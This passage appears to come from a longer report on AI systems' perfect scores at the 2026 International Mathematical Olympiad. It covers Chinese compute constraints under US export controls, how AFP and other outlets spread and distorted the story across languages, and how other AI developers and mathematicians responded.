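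The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Huawei has partly made up for its slower chips by linking 384 of them into one system, whereas NVIDIA's standard rack links 72.

An Olympiad run on Huawei's Ascend chips would not prove that China can do without foreign hardware, either. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

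### The November rule on remote access

American export controls had long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this access by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026). *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100* (Hart, 2026) reports that the November rules also restrict Chinese chip designers to TSMC's older manufacturing processes.

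The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing a South China Morning Post report, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and says it would rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's estimated output for the year.

According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign computing entirely. This could greatly increase the lag, which grows by a day every day until the next release. If Moonshot's models come out three months behind, the lag reaches nine months just before the next major release when releases are six months apart, and fifteen months when they are a year apart. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, or a strong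 release from another Chinese company, would reduce both figures.

Moonshot forecasts a complete loss of access, which may not happen if the US government grants licences or if enforcement is weak. Moonshot also has an interest in how people see the controls, though it is not obvious which way that would bias its forecast. The rule is too recent to have affected any of the scores reported so far.

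### Whether the controls are working

One reading is that the controls are holding Chinese developers back. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Shilov reports that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

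Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the shortage of computing power was due to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Lifting the controls alone would not let Chinese start-ups buy chips on that scale.

The other reading is that Chinese developers have worked around the controls by becoming more efficient. They have a small share of the world's computing power but have mostly stayed two to eight months behind the American leaders. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies get more out of scarce chips, for example by processing many users' requests together. Luong also credits open releases with helping Chinese developers innovate near the frontier despite the shortage.

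Efficiency cannot be the only explanation, because Chinese companies have also had more American chips than export controls were meant to allow. Some of their apparent efficiency may be due to unrecorded hardware. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rented computing power abroad.

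The two readings are compatible, because efficient methods can keep a developer within a few months of the leaders while a shortage of chips stops it from catching up. The shortage would also matter less at an Olympiad than in research. A company with a few thousand spare chips can make hundreds of attempts at six problems, but it may not be able to work through thousands of open problems, as OpenAI did. This may partly explain why Chinese systems matched the maximum score in Shanghai but have proved fewer famous theorems, although no published experiment has separated the effect of chips from that of the models.

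## News coverage and the response of other AI developers

Outside China, many people probably learned of the perfect scores from a short news agency story or a translation of it. Such a story was too short to cover harnesses, marking schemes or estimates of the lag between countries. Reporters and translators left out some details that would have made the Chinese results look weaker and others that would have made them look stronger.

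### From company statements to AFP

Caixun's item on Huawei's result, published on the night of 21 July, was closer to a press release than a news report. It quoted only Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president. The portal China.com ran the item on its home-appliance channel, above a standard disclaimer that the article was not a basis for buying or selling.

Zhong's more detailed article for IT168 the next afternoon cited unnamed people in the industry who said the result had implications for proving theorems, verifying chip designs and designing drug molecules. Zhong also warned that full marks showed first-rate reasoning only under restricted conditions, and that applying it to open-ended real-world problems was still the main challenge. Few later reports in other languages were as cautious.

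That evening, Richard Chen's report in the South China Morning Post credited only Xiaohongshu. The news agency AFP covered both companies in one story, which outlets around the world carried on 23 July. AFP also reported that seven of the 666 students had full marks, that Google's system had needed two to three days in 2024, and that the investor Deedy Das had got 42 points from four other AI systems in an unofficial test.

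The AFP story omits Dolinar's confirmation of Huawei's score, although Huawei had already published it. AFP quotes only the two companies and Das, so its readers had less evidence for the score than readers of Huawei's own announcement did. AFP also credits "Celia", the English name of Huawei's assistant, while the Chinese announcement names a competition agent. Huawei phone owners who read the AFP story could easily conclude that their phone's assistant had solved all six problems.

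### One story in many languages

The Philippine broadcaster GMA reprinted the whole AFP story as *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Kenya's The Standard ran *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* in its business section with AFP's byline. India's NDTV reproduced AFP's text with a new summary and the headline *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

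Translations followed within hours. Naya Diganta (2026) published a Bengali version in Bangladesh, and ABC Color published *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) in Paraguay. The Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT took its version, *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026), from the Baltic news agency BNS and filed it under education. Al Bayan published an Arabic version, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يحقق العلامة الكاملة لأول مرة في أصعب مسابقة رياضيات عالمية* (2026), in the United Arab Emirates.

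The Ukrainian site InternetUA took the story from NV, another Ukrainian site. NV had drawn on the science site TechXplore, which had carried AFP's report. The versions in five languages add almost no independent evidence because they all trace back to that report, which relied on two company statements and Das's post on LinkedIn.

A smaller part of the coverage drew on the South China Morning Post. On the evening of 23 July, the Russian technology site SecurityLab published Antipov (2026), *42 из 42 баллов. Нейросеть установила абсолютный рекорд на Международной математической олимпиаде*. Antipov linked to Richard Chen's report and, like Chen, named only Xiaohongshu. AFP's story about both companies had been online for most of the day by then, but Antipov called dots-note-3.0 the first AI system to get the maximum score in the contest. SecurityLab also offered the article in Spanish.

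*Chinese artificial intelligence conquers the mathematics Olympics* (O'Sullivan, 2026) appeared on IrishDentist, a general news site despite its name. The article seems to be a machine translation from Italian. Its picture still has an Italian caption, and one sentence calls the contest "SILT", probably because the software misread *l'IMO* ("the IMO") as *limo*, the Italian word for silt.

### Which details survived

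Das's results came in the last three paragraphs of AFP's story, the part that editors usually cut first. They often survived all the same.

| Report | Main source | Credited with 42 | Mentions the other systems that scored 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caixun | Huawei's statement | Huawei | No |
| Zhong | Partly Huawei | Huawei | No |
| Richard Chen | Partly Xiaohongshu's website | Xiaohongshu | No |
| GMA | AFP, in full | Both | Yes |
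| NDTV | AFP, in full | Both | Yes |
| Al Bayan | AFP, rewritten | Both | Yes, also in the sub-headline |
| InternetUA | AFP, through two other sites | Both | Yes |
| Antipov | South China Morning Post | Xiaohongshu | No |
| O'Sullivan | An Italian article | Both | No |

In this small group, whether a report included the other scores depended more on the outlet's source than on its editing. All four reports that clearly came from AFP kept those scores. The first three reports in the table may have come out before Das posted the results, in which case their writers could not have included them. They could have mentioned Axiom Math's computer-checked solutions, public since 17 July, but Axiom had no IMO score to report.

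The short summaries on NDTV's and ABC Color's pages name only the two Chinese companies. Someone who read only those summaries would reasonably assume that American models had failed to reach 42, although models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so in Das's test.

AFP's paragraphs about Das, the source of the best evidence against a Chinese lead, also had gaps, which the reprints repeated. AFP did not report who marked the solutions. It identified Das as a partner at Menlo Ventures but did not mention that Menlo was an investor in two of the companies tested, Axiom and Anthropic, which gave Das a financial interest. Sacra's company profile *Axiom Math* dates Menlo's involvement with Axiom to its first funding round, in October 2025.

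Al Bayan made the largest changes to AFP's text. AFP had reported that the companies had to submit their answers "within a specified time limit". Al Bayan wrote that both companies had confirmed that the limit was similar to the students'. NVIDIA's later account of two 4.5-hour sessions suggests that the limits were similar, but neither Chinese company appears to have said so.

The newspaper also altered a quotation. Das had written that "the frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math". In Al Bayan's Arabic version, translated back into English, the models have "officially surpassed one of the hardest mathematical tests in the world". The change turned Das's claim that the exam has become too easy to measure the best AI into praise for passing a hard exam.

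### Humans and machines

AFP's headlines in 2025 and 2026 present the contest as a race between people and machines. *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), as SpaceDaily titled the first story, stressed that five students got full marks and that neither Google's nor OpenAI's model did. In 2026, GMA and The Standard ran AFP's story under headlines in which AI "catches up with humans".

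The two headlines make sense if "humans" means only the students with perfect scores, who were about 1% of the contestants in 2026. AI had caught up with the rest much earlier, since Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. The change from "beat" to "catches up" also depended on a single exceptionally hard problem, the only one of six that the leading AI systems had failed to solve in 2025.

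24 Kanal's *Математичний тріумф машин: ШІ вперше показав абсолютний результат на олімпіаді* (2026) called the scores a "mathematical triumph of machines". The news in Shanghai was that AI systems had written six complete proofs that satisfied the IMO's graders. The article's summary instead describes algorithms catching up with people at complex calculations, although computers overtook people at calculation many decades ago.

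### China and the West

O'Sullivan gives the strongest version of the national story, calling the scores a sign of "a technological overtaking that the West can no longer ignore" and arguing that China has stopped chasing and now "dictates the pace" in some of the most prestigious scientific contests.

O'Sullivan sensibly adds in the same article that the result "does not automatically demonstrate overall Chinese superiority over US AI", because one benchmark cannot measure reliability, open scientific work, hardware or everyday quality. But O'Sullivan still treats China's lead in olympiad mathematics as established, and the missing American scores matter most to that claim. The first officially graded 42s came from China, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which have no known official scores, reached 42 unofficially within days. A reader who knew this could still be impressed by the Chinese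 systems but would have no reason to think they were leading.

The early Chinese reports were milder. Caixun presented the score as a breakthrough for Huawei's AI, and Zhong presented it as a sign of China's continuing investment in AI for basic science. Neither compared China with the United States. These few articles are not a fair sample of the Chinese press, but they show that the story of China overtaking the United States did not come directly from Huawei's announcement.

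That week, on 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling a different Chinese model, Kimi K3, from Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions. Kimi K3 was the only Chinese model in Das's test. Coverage of the test presented it as an equal of the American models, and AFP's story does not mention the accusation.

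### Mistakes and their consequences

Some of the errors were harmless. NDTV's summary places the perfect scores at the 2024 Olympiad, but the article below it gives the correct history, so a reader could spot the mistake. InternetUA's translation turned the "gold-level scores" of 2025 into gold medals, which AI systems cannot win.

MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 Benchmarks Explained*, a post on a software company's blog, contains a more serious one. It credits Anthropic's model with solving "42 out of 42 problems". The exam has six problems, and 42 is the number of points. The mistake makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. If all problems were equally hard, a system with a 61% chance on each would solve six out of six about once in 20 tries. To solve 42 out of 42 that often, it would need a chance of

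0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.93

on each. Someone who believed the blog would therefore credit Opus 5 with more reliability than Anthropic's actual 24 solutions can establish.

MindStudio also calls 29 points the "historical" threshold for gold. By that standard, ByteDance's 30 points in 2025 would count as gold, although the threshold that year was 35.

The most misleading mistake was to credit Xiaohongshu's July score to dots3-note Preview, the model the company released to the public. Van Weelie corrected this in August. People who believed it might assume that anyone could now download a system with a perfect IMO score, or they might get a worse result from the released model and wrongly conclude that the July score was false.

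### Coverage by large American and British outlets

Reuters, Bloomberg, the New York Times, the Guardian, Nature, New Scientist and Scientific American do not seem to have reported the 2026 scores, though one of them may have run a short item that is hard to find. In 2025, by contrast, Reuters covered Google's and OpenAI's golds. Its story, which ran in Malaysia as The Star's *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition, while OpenAI also claims win* (2025), described the results as "signaling a breakthrough in math capabilities".

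There are several innocent explanations for the limited coverage. Perfect scores were a fairly predictable next step after the first gold-level scores, which had surprised people a year earlier. Editors with space for one story about Chinese AI that week could also choose the accusations against Moonshot, which involved possible sanctions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and science reporters also had new Fields Medals to cover, which are among the highest honours in mathematics.

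National bias may also have played a part, since American and British readers know Google and OpenAI far better than Xiaohongshu, but the coverage alone cannot show whether it did. A lack of stories in well-known newspapers does not make the scores less likely to be true, because the graders in Shanghai decide the official marks.

### How other developers responded

AFP expected other laboratories to announce their scores "in the coming days". Anthropic was the first large American laboratory to do so, but its score was unofficial. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports 42 points, came out on 24 July, the day after AFP's story. The card was probably not a reply to the Chinese companies, since a system card covers the many tests a company runs before releasing a model, and the Olympiad was just one of them.

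Xiaohongshu had called a perfect score "extremely challenging", but Anthropic reported one for Opus 5, a model it did not present as its best. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale.

Das went further, saying that AI had "moved well past IMO math." That fits the results American models had already achieved on harder tests by July. It fits Kimi K3 less well, since it solved fewer than half of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

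Cline, the coding-agent company, focused on price rather than the perfect scores, which it said others had already covered "extensively". In its headline, Cline described DeepSeek as winning gold for 12 cents, although DeepSeek had not entered the contest and the gold depended on generous marking by other models. Cline emphasised that DeepSeek V4 Flash had cost about 140 times less than Claude Fable 5, but DeepSeek's 30 points were doubtful and Claude's 41 much more secure, so the ratio does not compare prices for equal work.

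The company predicted that models running on phones would solve the 2027 problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 142 gigabytes, roughly ten times the memory of a high-end phone. But SU-01, which has only 30 billion parameters, reached gold level on the 2025 problems by checking and revising its own work. The prediction is therefore bold but not absurd, at least if the phone can spend many hours on each problem.

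NVIDIA was the only other developer known to have an official score. On 3 September, six weeks after AFP's story, it released one of the models behind its entry, on a page titled *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*. The licence permits commercial use, but NVIDIA recommends running the model on at least eight of its data-centre chips, so the release is more useful to laboratories than to hobbyists.

NVIDIA writes on that page that the model was "part of an ensemble system" with a "gold-medal level score". This wording credits the whole system and so avoids the confusion that surrounded dots3-note. The page does not give the score, which was 30 points according to the technical report.

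None of the news reports quotes anyone at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Moonshot, DeepSeek or ByteDance about the two Chinese scores. Researchers at those companies may well have commented elsewhere, as Demis Hassabis and Noam Brown did during the 2025 dispute. Their views could matter a good deal, since they know how their own unreleased systems did on the same problems.

### Mathematicians' attention to harder tests

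Mathematicians commented widely on the AI scores of 2025. One wrote in Scientific American that the models "just got a good grade on a single test", and compared them with a team of students, much as Terence Tao did. Mathematicians seem to have published little about the perfect scores, and Dolinar is the only IMO official known to have commented publicly on either of them.

One likely reason is that mathematicians had already moved on to research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) described Olympiad problems as "challenging puzzles with known answers, not open questions". According to the article, some mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began to experiment with it after the 2025 results and found that it could help with new mathematics. By July 2026, far fewer sceptics remained who would be surprised by a perfect score.

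In June, Nature and Scientific American had covered First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set ten research-level problems that the models had not seen. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI system solved six of them. That score was soon out of date, as an internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems by 1 August, and more famous problems were solved in the autumn.

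First Proof's organisers paid experts to mark the answers. Team member Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, called the marking "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's report. The organisers also wanted to test only models that the public could use. No Chinese developer took part; the four entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups in the United States, Switzerland and Denmark. Under the public-access rule, Xiaohongshu could now enter dots3-note Preview, but neither of the systems that scored 42 in Shanghai would qualify.
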